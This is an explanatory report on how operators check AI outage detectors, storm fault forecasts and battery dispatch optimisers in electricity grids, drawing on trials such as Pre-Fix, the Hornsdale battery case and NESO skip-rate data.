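| Missing or implausible inputs | Every forecast | Key feed over 30 minutes late, or reading outside physical limits | Control-room shift leader | Use the backup feed; switch to the fallback after one hour |
| Large individual errors | Every half-hour | Two successive errors above 300 MW | Control-room shift leader | Call the forecaster and consider more reserve |
| Lasting bias (CUSUM) | Daily | Sum above 5 in either direction | Forecasting lead | Find the cause within two working days; repair, correct by hand or retrain |
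| Skill against the baseline | Weekly | Below 0.4 for four weeks | Forecasting lead | Train and test a candidate |
| Shortfalls at the evening peak | Monthly | More than one hour above 400 MW | Reserve planner | Raise reserve and review performance on extreme days |
| Scheduled retraining | Every three months | Candidate worse than the current model on average or on extreme days | Forecasting lead | Keep the current version |
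| New version during staged release | Daily | Average error 30 MW above the old version's over two weeks, or a new miss above 400 MW | Forecasting lead | Roll back |
| Supplier's version number | Daily, and on notice of a change | Any change that staff have not tested | Supplier manager | Return to the frozen version or use the fallback |
| Fallback | Daily in shadow; live drill twice a year | Average error above 350 MW over a month, or a switch that takes over 15 minutes | Control-room manager | Repair it, recalculate reserve and repeat the drill |
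| Alarms | Monthly, and after each update | No alarm within 20 days of data with a 150 MW artificial bias, or no response within one working day | Engineer outside the forecasting team | Repair the alarm and recheck errors since the last successful test |
| Case for keeping the model | Yearly, and after serious incidents | Skill below 0.1 for three months despite two retrainings, no named owner, or no users | Head of operations | Replace or retire the model |

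## How is AI outage detection checked when real faults are rare?

An outage detector is harder to check than a demand forecast because almost all the equipment it monitors is working normally, and a fault it misses may leave no record. Thousands of correct "no fault" results are little evidence that it will detect a real fault.

### Detecting an outage and predicting one

Smart meters give the most direct evidence of an outage. Many use stored energy to send a "last gasp" message when they lose power, and software compares the silent meters with a map of the network. If every meter beyond a fuse has lost power and those before it still respond, the fuse has probably blown. Customer calls also help, but fewer than 20% of affected customers report an outage, according to *Smart Meters Can Reduce Power Outages and Restoration Time*, a guide from NEMA, a US manufacturers' association. Line sensors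 record the shape of the current, which a neural network can match to those from earlier faults. Weather data shows where faults are likely, and image models are used to find cracked insulators or overhanging branches in drone and helicopter photographs.

The same signals can reveal dangers that do not cut off supply. *Using Smart Meter data and analytics to detect live wires down* (Cherrie, 2019) describes how Southern California Edison searches data from over 5 million meters for fallen wires that are still live, but gives no accuracy figures.

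Detection means finding a current problem, such as a power cut on a street or a damaged cable, rather than predicting when the cable will fail or how many faults tomorrow's storm will cause. A crew can confirm an outage within hours. A prediction can be checked only if it states a time period, because a warning that a cable "will fail" can never be proved wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

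Recall is the share of real outages that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The false-positive rate is the share of checks with no outage that still raise an alarm. Some people call this the false-alarm rate, while others use that name for the number of false alarms per day, so staff need to know which one a supplier means. With $TP$ for true alarms, $FP$ for false alarms, $FN$ for missed outages and $TN$ for correct silence:

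$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Suppose the detector in the invented region makes 100,000 checks a day, of which 20 concern real outages. It has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outage | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No outage | 100 | 99,880 | 99,980 |
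| Total | 119 | 99,881 | 100,000 |

Only 19 of the 119 alarms are real, a precision of 16%. A crew that responded to every alarm would find nothing on about five trips out of six. Overall accuracy is useless here because 99.9% of the checks were correct, and a detector that never raised an alarm would score even higher, at 99.98%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

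Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even when the false positive rate is very low. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) tested a fault detector that uses 20-millisecond stretches of data, and found 3 false positives in 117,286 stretches recorded before a fault. A day contains 4.32 million such stretches, so the same rate would give about 110 false positives a day on a single line. The paper warns against treating its figure as a rate of false disconnections. The test left out the further logic that real protection equipment has, such as waiting for a signal to persist. The test data also contained no harmless disturbances that might fool a detector, such as a large motor starting.

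Operators can raise precision by having software "ping" nearby meters after an alarm to see whether they reply. If pinging confirms 98% of the true alarms in the invented region and rejects 90% of the false ones, crews receive about 19 true and 10 false alarms a day, and precision rises to 65%. EPRI, a research institute that works with electricity companies, reports that pings can also identify outages involving a live fallen wire.

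Extra checks lengthen the detection delay, the time between the start of an outage and the alarm. *Quick Line Outage Identification in Urban Distribution Grids via Smart Meters* (2021) simulated a detector that combines evidence from successive meter readings. As with drift detectors, reducing false alarms lengthens the delay. In theory, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds roughly the same amount of delay.

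In Britain, meters report an outage only after three minutes, because network companies try to restore power automatically within that time, according to Ofgem's *Smart Energy Code (SEC) Modification Proposal (MP) 096* (2022). This sets a minimum delay for detection that relies on meter reports. Average delay can also be misleading because it covers only the outages that the detector found, so a detector that misses all the difficult ones may look faster than one that finds them late.

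### Where ground truth comes from

Crew reports give the cause and place of a fault, but the start time they record may be that of the first customer call. Switching records show when equipment opened or closed and whether the work was planned. Messages from meters show when power returned. SSEN, which runs networks in northern Scotland and southern England, planned to use these messages to find second faults, since homes still without power after a repair may be cut off by another fault (SSEN, 2021).

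Staff need to compare these records because each can be wrong or incomplete. National Grid Electricity Distribution, another British network company, ran a trial called Pre-Fix to find developing faults on its high-voltage lines and cables. *Pre-Fix System and Operational Learning Report* (Shirley, Jupe and colleagues, 2024) describes a surge that seemed to put one cable at high risk of failure, until fault reports showed that it coincided with switching. The Smart Energy Code Company found that some British meters send false outage alerts after a software update, because the update cuts power to their communications unit. EPRI lists distinguishing communication failures from outages among the main difficulties of using meter data.

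Staff also have to decide in advance what counts as a correct alarm. Pre-Fix counted a location as correct if the fault was in the predicted section of the circuit. If a rule accepted any fault on the same line within a month, some alarms would be correct by chance.

Missed faults are undercounted because crews investigate only when there is an alarm. The records may omit an outage that affects three homes while their owners are away, or a fault that clears itself. Recall calculated from known faults is therefore too high.

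In a pilot at the US utility Georgia Power, software from Sense had found 15 confirmed faults caused by vegetation by October 2025. Sense (2026) reports "zero false negatives", meaning that the pilot had missed no confirmed fault of this kind. If the true miss rate were $m$, the chance of finding all 15 would be $(1-m)^{15}$, which is still 5% when $m$ is 18%. The record is consistent with missing nearly one fault in five, even if someone would have noticed every miss. UK Power Networks was more cautious with a tool for lightning faults. Its 2021 trial captured 37 events, and the company required the tool to recognise 200 before entering routine use. With no misses in 200 events, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the miss rate.

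### When a repair removes the evidence

Suppose the AI flags 40 cable joints as likely to fail within three months, and crews replace them all. No joint fails, but that would be true whether all 40 warnings were right or all were wrong.

Retraining can make this worse if the records list the 40 joints as "did not fail", because the next model may learn that the warning signs are harmless. Staff should record them as "repaired, outcome unknown", which statisticians call censored data. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few examples of equipment that ran until it failed.

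Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that once doctors act on an alert, the patient's later data no longer show what would have happened without the alert. Alert counts calculated from old records therefore apply only to "silent" alerts, on which nobody acts. Shadow running produces silent alerts on a grid. Pre-Fix came close to shadow running, because National Grid did not use its results to restore power during the trial, and several flagged circuits ran until they failed. The company learned which warnings were right, but customers lost power in faults that an earlier repair might have prevented.

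Waiting to see whether a flagged part fails is unacceptable if the fault could start a fire or injure someone. Engineers can instead remove the part and examine it, which shows whether it was damaged but not when it would have failed. For less dangerous defects, an operator could choose a few flagged parts at random, delay their repair by some weeks and monitor them closely.

### Looking for missed faults

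**Random inspections** of equipment the AI has not flagged are the most direct way to find the defects it misses. Suppose the invented region has 10,000 sections of line. The AI flags 200, and crews find defects in 120 of them. Crews also inspect 300 of the other 9,800 sections, chosen at random, and find three defects. At that rate, the AI would have missed about 98 defects in total, giving it a recall (the share of all defects it flagged) of 55%. Because this estimate is based on only three defects, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 290, which puts recall between about 30% and 86%. Inspecting more sections would narrow the range but cost more.

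National Grid checked Pre-Fix on a small scale by running an electrical test for weak insulation on eight cable sections that Pre-Fix had flagged and three quiet ones for comparison. The test found signs of weakness in all eight flagged sections and little or none in the quiet ones. Pre-Fix had detected about 70% of the weak points the test found. On overhead lines, helicopter crews found a matching problem on four of the five circuits they were asked to check. On another patrol, a crew found two insulators with hairline cracks that Pre-Fix had missed.

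Staff can compare the AI's detections with outages found through conventional protective relays and customer calls. Relays disconnect a line when they sense a fault, whether or not the AI is working. If relays and calls reveal 400 outages in a month and the AI detected 380 of them, its estimated recall is 95%. The estimate is too high if the AI and the conventional methods tend to miss the same small outages.

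**Injected test signals** give staff the exact time and location of each fault. In 2024, a follow-on project at National Grid tested sensors on a high-voltage cable by deliberately creating events at a UK Power Networks training centre. Operators can also feed recordings of old faults into the live software, labelled as tests so that nobody sends a crew. These tests measure recall and delay directly, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to include.

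### What National Grid measured

The Pre-Fix trial ran from June 2022 to March 2024. Fixed rules in the sensors decided when to record a disturbance, a neural network classified its likely cause, and other calculations estimated its location. The report is by staff of National Grid and its project partner Nortech, so it isn't an independent evaluation, but it gives the misses as well as the successes:

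| Task | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording faults that occurred | 111 of 173 (64%) | 41 of the misses occurred because the monitor lost its own power |
| Reporting blown fuses | 5 of 9 (56%) | Three more fuses blew where no monitor was working |
| Locating faults between the wires of a line | 23 of 24 (96%) | The one failure was 1,500 m out |
| Locating faults from a wire to earth | 0 of 12 | Estimates were 1,500–3,000 m out |
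| Locating faults before they cut off supply | 16 of 17 (94%) | Automatic processing missed two; staff apparently recovered one later from filtered data |

Excluding the monitors that lost power raises the first figure from 64% to 84%. The higher figure helps engineers improve the recording rules. A control room should plan with the lower one, because it cannot respond to a fault the system did not record, whatever the reason. Shirley and colleagues recommend powering the monitors from the substation's batteries. Sensors can also be out of action for other reasons. During the project, National Grid had to raise their availability from 65%, at which even a perfect algorithm would miss about a third of faults, to over 95%.

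The system reported five of the nine blown fuses (56%), all before any customer called. Those five served an average of 68 customers each, while the four it missed served an average of nine, so the system detected the outage for about 90% of the affected customers.

Pre-Fix flagged 78 of the 126 lines it monitored, too many to repair at once. Staff tried ranking them by bursts of heat energy at the defect. All ten lines that failed or had a confirmed defect had shown such a burst and were in the top 30. Another 13 had shown a burst but had not failed by the time of the report. The precision of this warning sign was therefore 10 out of 23, or 43%, and could rise if some of the 13 fail later.

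The success rate for locating developing faults fell as more results came in. National Grid's *Project Pre-Fix* (2024), published three months after the main report, gives 24 correct out of 29, or 83%. This includes 10 out of 12 for cables and 14 out of 17 for overhead lines, which had few confirmed results in the first report.

Finding faults sooner is worthwhile only if customers get their power back sooner, and Pre-Fix did not test whether they do. An independent study of US utilities, described by MIT Sloan, found that outages became 5.5% shorter after utilities installed smart meters, but the number of outages did not change. The 5.5% reflects the meters and everything utilities did with them, not AI alone, yet it is far below the 30–50% that the International Energy Agency estimates for AI fault detection.

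### Detection during storms

Storms make outages more common, which by itself raises precision. If 2,000 of the invented region's 100,000 daily checks concern real outages, the same detector gives 1,900 true alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of 95%. But storms also damage the sensors and communications that the detector depends on. If recall falls to 70% and the false-positive rate rises to 1%, the detector gives 1,400 true alarms and 980 false ones, and misses 600 outages. Staff should therefore report storm days separately, because a yearly average would mostly describe calm weather.

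Meter data is incomplete even in normal conditions. According to LCP Delta's *Switching up the smart system* (2026), about 25% of British homes have no smart meter and over 7% of the meters do not communicate, so operators can get data from only about 70% of homes, and coverage varies by area. In a widespread outage, many last-gasp messages fail to arrive. T&D World's *After the Storm* describes a commercial network designed to deliver at least 25% of the messages from each transformer within 30 seconds. For a transformer that serves eight homes, the minimum is two messages, which is enough to suggest a fault but not to show which homes are without power. In the simulations of *Distribution Grid Line Outage Identification with Unknown Pattern and Performance Guarantee* (2023), the false-alarm rate rose from 0.7% to 21.9% when only half the meters supplied data.

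Other sources of evidence can fail at the same time. Storm Arwen caused about 9,700 faults in Britain in November 2021, and the UK government's review found that the storm overwhelmed the network companies' customer contact systems. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major disturbance on the transmission network can set off hundreds or even thousands of control-room alarms.

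Since detection is least reliable in storms, some companies try to predict the damage and prepare for it. SP Energy Networks, which serves parts of Scotland, England and Wales, is testing Predict4Resilience, a tool that forecasts the number of faults in each district up to five days ahead and gives amber or red warnings. Putting crews on standby does not stop trees from falling on lines, so the forecasts can still be checked against the faults that occur. Warnings that lead to repairs are harder to check because the repair may prevent the predicted fault.

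Severe storms are rare, so there is too little data to estimate extreme fault counts in the same way as ordinary ones. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell, 2026) describes how the model estimates ordinary fault counts from past weather and faults, and uses a separate statistical distribution for the extremes. On windy days without a red event, it gave lower probabilities of a red warning than a simpler model did. The researchers are at the University of Glasgow, a partner in the project.

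The first winter trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025. SP Energy Networks' *Predict4Resilience* (2025) reports that the forecasts' calibration was satisfactory but that there were few critical events. The best evidence is from Storm Éowyn in January 2025. Three days ahead, the system gave a high probability of a red event in every district except Merseyside, and red events occurred in those same districts.

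The company's headline figure is weaker evidence. SP Energy Networks' *Jennifer Reoch meets the team behind our storm prediction technology trial* (2026) reports "96% accuracy" on the worst day of Storm Amy in October 2025. This figure appears to come from comparing a forecast of 208 faults with the 200 that occurred, both given in the company's November 2025 presentation. This is a good result for one day, but errors in different districts can cancel out in the total.

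Replaying past storms gives staff more cases to test. A fair replay uses the weather forecast that was available at the time and a model that was not trained on that storm. Predict4Resilience lets users replay its old forecasts, according to SP Energy Networks' *Predict4Resilience SIF Beta Phase* (2025). There are fewer records of what staff thought of the forecasts. The company asked them to fill in feedback forms during storms, but it received few and replaced the forms with meetings.

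A replay also depends on accurate fault records. The winter trial missed some red events, especially after Éowyn, and SP Energy Networks attributes this to late fault reporting rather than to the model. That is plausible, because a fault from Friday that staff log on Sunday makes Friday's forecast look too high and Sunday's too low. The company could test this by correcting the start times from switching and meter records, scoring the stored forecasts again, and attributing any remaining misses to the model.

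## How are battery dispatch and automated balancing supervised?

Meters record a battery's power every few seconds, so its operator can soon tell whether the battery followed an instruction, but it is harder to tell whether the instruction was a good one. Staff therefore have to judge decisions as well as forecasts, and they need limits that take effect before a bad instruction reaches the equipment.

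### The dispatch loop

Battery control software repeats four steps, often every few minutes. It first forecasts prices and grid needs over the coming hours. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best plan the battery can carry out, then decides when to charge, discharge or wait. The software sends the first part of the plan to the battery as an instruction. Finally, it measures the response and updates the state of charge. System operators use a similar loop for a whole grid, with an optimiser that searches for the cheapest instructions that balance supply and demand without overloading any lines.

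An accurate forecast can still lead to a poor decision. A battery with two hours of energy to sell needs to know which two hours will pay most, and the average error of a price forecast does not measure that. Here are two forecasts for an evening in the invented region, in pounds per MWh:

| Hour | Actual price | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 120 | 150 | 118 |
| 18:00 | 100 | 130 | 84 |
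| 19:00 | 70 | 100 | 86 |

Forecast A is £30 too high in every hour but ranks the hours correctly, so a battery that follows it sells at 17:00 and 18:00. Forecast B has an average error of only about £11, but a battery that follows it sells at 17:00 and 19:00 instead.

Even with a perfect forecast, faults later in the loop can cause poor dispatch. The optimiser may assume the battery can store 200 MWh when ageing has reduced its capacity to 180 MWh, or the battery may receive its instruction too late.

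### Measuring the decisions

Staff can put a price on such mistakes by comparing the battery's profit with the profit it would have made under perfect foresight, meaning with every price known in advance:

$$\text{captured value} = \frac{\text{actual profit}}{\text{profit with perfect foresight}}$$

Suppose the region's 100 MW, 200 MWh battery loses no energy in charging and discharging. It fills up at £20 per MWh, which costs £4,000. It then follows forecast B and sells 100 MWh at £120 and 100 MWh at £70, for a profit of £15,000. Selling in the best two hours would have made a profit of £18,000, so the battery earned 83% of the possible profit, £3,000 less than the maximum.

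No real battery captures 100% for long, so staff also need a baseline, such as selling in the same two hours every day. To find the cause of the lost £3,000, they can re-run the optimiser with the actual prices. If it now chooses 17:00 and 18:00, the forecast caused the loss. If it still chooses 19:00, they should look for an error in the optimiser or its settings.

Suppose the system operator had also paid this battery to have 100 MWh ready as reserve at 21:00, but the battery had bought back only 40 MWh by then. If a power station had failed, the battery could have run at full power for 24 minutes instead of an hour. The captured value would still be 83%, because it includes only the evening's energy trades.

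The perfect-foresight calculation should therefore include the battery's obligations. If the 100 MWh had been committed throughout the evening, the battery could have sold only the other 100 MWh, for a profit of £10,000. A battery that sold all 200 MWh and made £15,000 would score 150%. Any score above 100% suggests that the battery broke a commitment.

Staff need several other measures alongside captured value:

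| Measure | How staff calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery against instruction | Power delivered divided by power instructed, plus the delay | A standby service gives no result until the grid needs it |
| Limit violations | Number, size and length of breaches of power, temperature, energy or network limits | A simple count treats a brief breach and a long one alike |
| State of charge before critical hours | Share of days with enough stored energy at a set time, such as 17:00 | The state of charge is itself an estimate |
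| Battery wear | Energy discharged divided by capacity, which gives the number of full cycles | Heat and long periods at full charge also age a battery |
| Skip rate | Share of cheaper energy that the system operator passed over for something more expensive | The result depends on which alternatives count as available |

Battery wear changes which trades are worth making. If each MWh discharged causes £10 of wear, the evening's sales cost another £2,000 and the profit falls to £13,000. An optimiser that ignores wear will accept trades with a margin of £5 per MWh, which lose money once wear is counted.

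British rules are starting to give the system operator better data for some of these measures. GC0166, a change to the grid's technical rules, requires battery operators to declare how much energy their batteries can deliver or absorb. NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) records that the control room became able to receive this data in June, and that operators had until 5 November to comply. For frequency response, ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reports that Ofgem approved a rule tying a battery's recorded availability to the data its operator submits, but rejected a scale of penalties for batteries that miss their availability target.

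### The Hornsdale battery

If nobody tests a standby service, a failure to deliver it can last for months. In 2019 Australia's system operator, AEMO, was paying the owner of the 100 MW Hornsdale battery in South Australia to stand ready to respond to sudden changes in grid frequency. *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, describes what went wrong, based on facts that both sides accepted.

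The battery's response depended on a setting called droop, which is roughly the percentage fall in frequency that brings out its full power. A lower droop gives a stronger response. The court's figures fit this formula, where $f$ is the frequency, $d$ is the droop and 49.85 Hz is the bottom of the normal range:

$$\text{response} = 100\ \text{MW} \times \frac{49.85 - f}{50 \times d}$$

The owner had agreed to a droop of 1.7%, which means delivering 41 MW at 49.5 Hz. On 23 July, Tesla, which helped to maintain the battery, updated its firmware (the software built into the equipment), and the droop changed to 3.7%. The battery could then deliver only 19 MW at 49.5 Hz, or 46% of the promised amount.

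The owner analysed the battery's response only after major disturbances and did not test it after the update. The first major disturbance came 78 days later, when a power station at Kogan Creek in Queensland failed and the battery delivered less than half of what it had offered. AEMO told the owner on 12 November, and Tesla corrected the setting two days later. By then the battery had been unable to comply fully with 185,738 of 197,508 instructions, or 94%.

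AEMO had paid A$6.4 million for the service over this period, and the owner later repaid A$3.4 million. The breaches were accidental and caused no actual loss or damage, but the court also imposed a penalty of A$900,000, partly because such failures are hard to detect before the grid needs the service.

The judgment attributes the failure to the firmware update and does not mention AI. Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022) reports that the owner's managing director also blamed a defective upgrade. An AI controller would be just as exposed to this kind of fault, because its instructions could all be correct while the battery delivers less than half the power.

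Afterwards the owner introduced real-time alarms, checks on firmware updates and a check of the battery's frequency response at least once a week. The weekly check uses small frequency deviations, so staff don't have to wait for a power station to fail. At 49.8 Hz, for example, the formula gives 5.9 MW with the correct droop and 2.7 MW with the wrong one. Measurement noise could hide this difference in a single check, but is unlikely to hide it over several weeks.

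### Limits that check every instruction

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) warns that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Engineers can therefore place a separate program between the optimiser and the battery to check every instruction against a short list of fixed rules, which they can test fully. These rules set limits on power, how fast power changes, temperature and stored energy, and keep the battery within the limits of the local network.

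Suppose the optimiser sets the region's battery to discharge at 100 MW for half an hour. The battery holds 120 MWh and must keep 100 MWh for reserve, so it can discharge only 20 MWh. The limit program therefore cuts the instructed rate to 40 MW.

The checks are independent only if a fault that causes errors in the optimiser does not also cause errors in the checks. If the optimiser and the limit program both read a faulty sensor that reports 120 MWh when the battery holds 60 MWh, the checks will pass an instruction that breaks the reserve commitment. The limit program should use its own measurements where possible, and the team that updates the optimiser should not be able to change the limits.

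An intervention can also cause problems. In the example, the system operator expected 100 MW and gets 40 MW. The limit program must report the change at once so that another plant can supply the missing 60 MW. The optimiser must receive the same report, or its next plan will overstate how much energy the battery has sold.

When the program rejects an instruction completely, it is safer to reduce power gradually and keep any frequency response running. Repeating the previous instruction might drain the battery, and stopping suddenly might disturb the grid.

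Operators need limits for the whole fleet as well as for each battery. Suppose the region's 600 MW of batteries consists of 12 units of 50 MW, each allowed to change its output by up to 10 MW a minute. If all 12 change in the same direction at that rate, the fleet's output changes by 120 MW a minute, which exceeds the region's limit of 100 MW even though each battery is within its own limit.

How often the program intervenes is itself a useful signal:

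$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\text{instructions changed or blocked}}{\text{instructions checked}}$$

The 12 batteries each receive an instruction every five minutes, for a total of 3,456 a day. Suppose the program normally changes about 35 of these a day, or 1%, and the number rises to 350 a day over a month. Revenue and delivery may still look normal because the limits are catching the errors. The optimiser may be using an outdated figure for battery capacity, a new version may contain a fault, or someone may have tampered with the data. Staff should find the cause before anyone relaxes the limits to stop the changes.

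A rate that falls to zero also needs investigation, because the checks may have stopped running. Staff can find out by sending deliberately invalid instructions to a test copy of the system. They should store the original instruction, the one the battery received, and the rule that changed it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the optimiser is behaving well or the limits keep correcting it.

NESO plans a similar division of work for parts of the network where lines are full. Control-room engineers would set the limits, and an optimiser would find the cheapest combination of plants and batteries within them, according to *NESO Roadmap 2026* by Modo Energy, which sells analysis of battery markets.

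### When many batteries react alike

One battery's errors have little effect on a large grid if other batteries make different errors. Suppose a fleet has 12 batteries, and the difference between each battery's output and its declared plan has a standard deviation of 10 MW. If these differences are independent, the fleet's total difference has a standard deviation of 10 × √12, or about 35 MW. If all 12 batteries use the same price forecast and make the same errors, the standard deviation of the total is 120 MW.

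The system operator can track how far the fleet is from independence:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_{\text{fleet}}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation for one battery and $\sigma_{\text{fleet}}$ is the standard deviation for their total. $R$ is 1 when the batteries vary independently and about 3.5 when all 12 move identically. A rise from 1.2 to 2.5 over a year would suggest that the owners have adopted similar software or are responding to the same signal. To find out which, the operator would have to ask them what software and forecasts they use.

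The problem is worse when the batteries' shared response moves the price peak they were all targeting. Operators can test for this by simulating the whole fleet with the optimisers running together. They can also spread out the response by starting the batteries at random times. If the starts are spread over ten minutes, a 600 MW jump becomes an average change of 60 MW a minute.

British batteries follow common strategies. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026) describes an increasingly common trade in which batteries charge cheaply through the Balancing Mechanism and sell in the wholesale market. In August 2026, wholesale trading earned batteries £44,000 per MW a year, the most since September 2021, while the Balancing Mechanism cost them £17,000.

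Another common pattern, which NESO calls repetitive re-trading, occurs where the lines are too full to carry away all the available power. NESO's *Skip rates* explains that a battery's operator may plan to export, accept an instruction not to, and then plan to export again in the next half-hour because the battery still has the energy. Each instruction may be the cheapest choice at the time, but a series of them can raise the cost of managing the full lines.

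In June 2026, NESO (2026) reported a growing number of unexpected changes in power that pushed frequency outside its normal range. It bought about 200–400 MW more of one fast frequency service while it investigated. NESO did not name batteries as the cause, and neither source on the trading patterns attributes those patterns to AI.

### Checks for market abuse

A strategy can raise costs for everyone else without being abusive. NESO describes re-trading as rational for the battery's owner and proposes changing the rules, for example by calling on generators before batteries in these areas or limiting how many times a battery can cycle while the line is full. NESO consulted on these proposals until 26 November 2026.

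Market monitors look for misconduct such as making false claims about availability, holding back capacity to raise the price, or trading in one market to move the price in another. False claims are the easiest to check, because staff can compare each offer with the battery's measured capability. At Hornsdale, 690 offers did not match what the battery could do, and the owner had to pay a penalty even though nobody intended to mislead AEMO.

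Excessive prices are harder to judge. Suppose a battery's owner in the invented region usually offers power at £90 per MWh but asks £400 on evenings when a line is full and no other plant can help. The owner may be exploiting the lack of competition, or may be able to sell the same energy for £380 an hour later, which would make £400 reasonable. Monitors therefore need to know the battery's state of charge and the owner's other opportunities to sell, as well as the battery's costs.

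An optimiser that learns from past profits could arrive at the £400 offer without anyone programming it to. If the firm has kept the software version and the inputs, investigators can re-run the decision without the information that the line was full. If the offer drops to £90, that information caused the increase.

They can also look for several firms whose offers stay well above cost for weeks, even though any one of them would profit by charging less. Optimisers might settle into this pattern without their owners communicating. Monitoring software needs maintenance too, as PJM found when changes in market data disabled its tool for spotting odd bids.

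Publishing more data would let outsiders carry out some of these checks, but it could also help traders exploit a power line that is at capacity. NESO does not publish its network constraint data, citing the data's sensitivity and REMIT, the regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets.

### How often does NESO pass over cheaper batteries?

A system operator's own choices also need checking. NESO records a skip when its control room accepts one offer or bid although a cheaper alternative was available. Energy that was cheap enough for NESO to have used it is "in merit", and the skip rate is

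$$\text{skip rate} = \frac{\text{in-merit energy that NESO passed over}}{\text{all in-merit energy}}$$

In July 2026, for example, NESO passed over 241 of 615 GWh, a skip rate of 39%. This rate reflects both software and human decisions. The Open Balancing Platform, an optimiser, prepares instructions for batteries and small plants and can send hundreds with one command, while engineers still make many other choices.

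NESO calculates the rate in two ways. One counts all actions in the Balancing Mechanism. The other, which NESO uses for its target, leaves out actions taken to manage the network so as to focus on balancing supply and demand. The calculation removes, in several stages, energy that the control room could not have used, such as power that a full line could not carry or power from plants that need more than half an hour's notice.

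By the second method, skip rates fell in the first half of 2026, but the improvement did not last into July:

| Period | All technologies | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 41% | 49% |
| January–June 2026 | 31% | 38% |
| July 2025 | 42% | 44% |
| July 2026 | 39% | 44% |

The battery figures for the two half-years come from ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). The average skip rate for all technologies was 31%, which missed NESO's target of 30%. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, attributes the progress to many small improvements, including better data and changes to systems. NESO also added a battery engineer role to the control room, staffed day and night.

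The skip rate can fall while the amount of skipped energy rises, as happened between July 2025 and July 2026. Skipped energy grew from 205 to 241 GWh, but in-merit energy grew faster. For batteries, both nearly tripled. In July 2026, NESO skipped 166 of the 374 GWh in merit from batteries, or 44%, compared with 26% for large gas plants. Batteries accounted for over two-thirds of all skipped energy that month. When NESO set the target, it acknowledged that many in the industry want the rate for batteries to match that for fossil fuels.

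Some skips save money. Suppose the invented region needs 25 MWh at 17:00 and another 25 MWh at 19:00. A battery holds 25 MWh, priced at £90 per MWh. Gas is available at 17:00 for £120 per MWh, and the only alternative to the battery at 19:00 costs £300 per MWh. Using the battery first costs £9,750 in total, while using gas first and saving the battery for 19:00 costs £5,250. The cheaper plan still counts as a skip at 17:00, because NESO assesses each five-minute period separately.

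NESO gives a similar explanation for July, suggesting that engineers may have committed slower plants early and kept batteries for later, then found that conditions had changed. This is plausible, but a skip rate cannot show whether keeping the batteries was worthwhile. To find out, NESO would have to re-run the day using the information engineers had at the time and compare the total cost.

In *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026), Modo Energy disputes that battery dispatch is improving. By its count, NESO accepted 5% of in-merit battery offers in August 2026, down from 12% a year earlier. It also reports that batteries offered more than twice as much energy that summer as the summer before, but NESO took almost the same amount.

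These figures seem to conflict with NESO's, since a skip rate of 44% means that NESO used 56% of the in-merit energy. The months differ, and Modo Energy's figure covers only offers to supply power, but NESO's skip rate for battery offers alone was also about 45% in July. Much of the gap probably comes from what each method counts as available. Estimates can vary widely, and Modo Energy's *Skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism* (2025) puts skipped battery energy in January 2025 at between 56 and 213 GWh.

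Older figures are even higher. An industry group complained of an 80% skip rate for batteries between November 2022 and May 2023, and Modo Energy's *Skip rates* (2024) puts the rate at 90% in December 2023 and 76% in August 2024. NESO cannot calculate its current measure for dates before December 2024 because it did not keep the data it needs, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent fall from these older figures comes from the change of method.

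NESO has also had to correct its own measurements. According to its *Skip Rate* (2026), NESO reissued all the published data in May 2025 because of inconsistencies, and again that November because of a software bug. It then used machine learning to look for the causes of skips and found that plants held back for frequency response strongly affected the results, because the method could wrongly count them as skipped. Skips behind full lines still need a separate measure. NESO (2026) agreed a method in March and aimed to publish results by June, but in August it said it would publish them later in the year.

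Skips appear to cost customers little. NESO has estimated that skips in balancing supply and demand cost £2.9 million a month, about 1% of July's total balancing cost. The estimate excludes skips behind power lines that are at capacity and the income that battery owners lose.

### NESO's Volta programme

Volta is NESO's programme to bring AI into dispatch. Its central project is the Grand Optimiser, which NESO is developing with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists four products: a design for how several optimisers would work together, a plan for fitting them into NESO's systems, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. These are designs for a future system, so they don't show how well it would dispatch a battery.

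Two smaller projects address scheduling and demand prediction. Engineers currently schedule power stations from a day ahead to four hours ahead, using a largely manual process of 47 steps. NESO's *Volta* project is meant to find out whether AI could recommend schedules and test them under different scenarios, according to its registration document. The other project, a £1.6 million collaboration with the University of Oxford and IBM, aims to improve real-time demand prediction. NESO expects better predictions to reduce the number of last-minute balancing actions.

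As part of Volta's plans for supervision, the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, is working on verification and validation, and the consultancy AFRY has compared dispatch systems, including how operators monitor decisions afterwards. In slides for an energy regulators' conference, Woodhouse (2026) lists performance monitoring to "review and improve" the optimiser over time as a key part of the programme.

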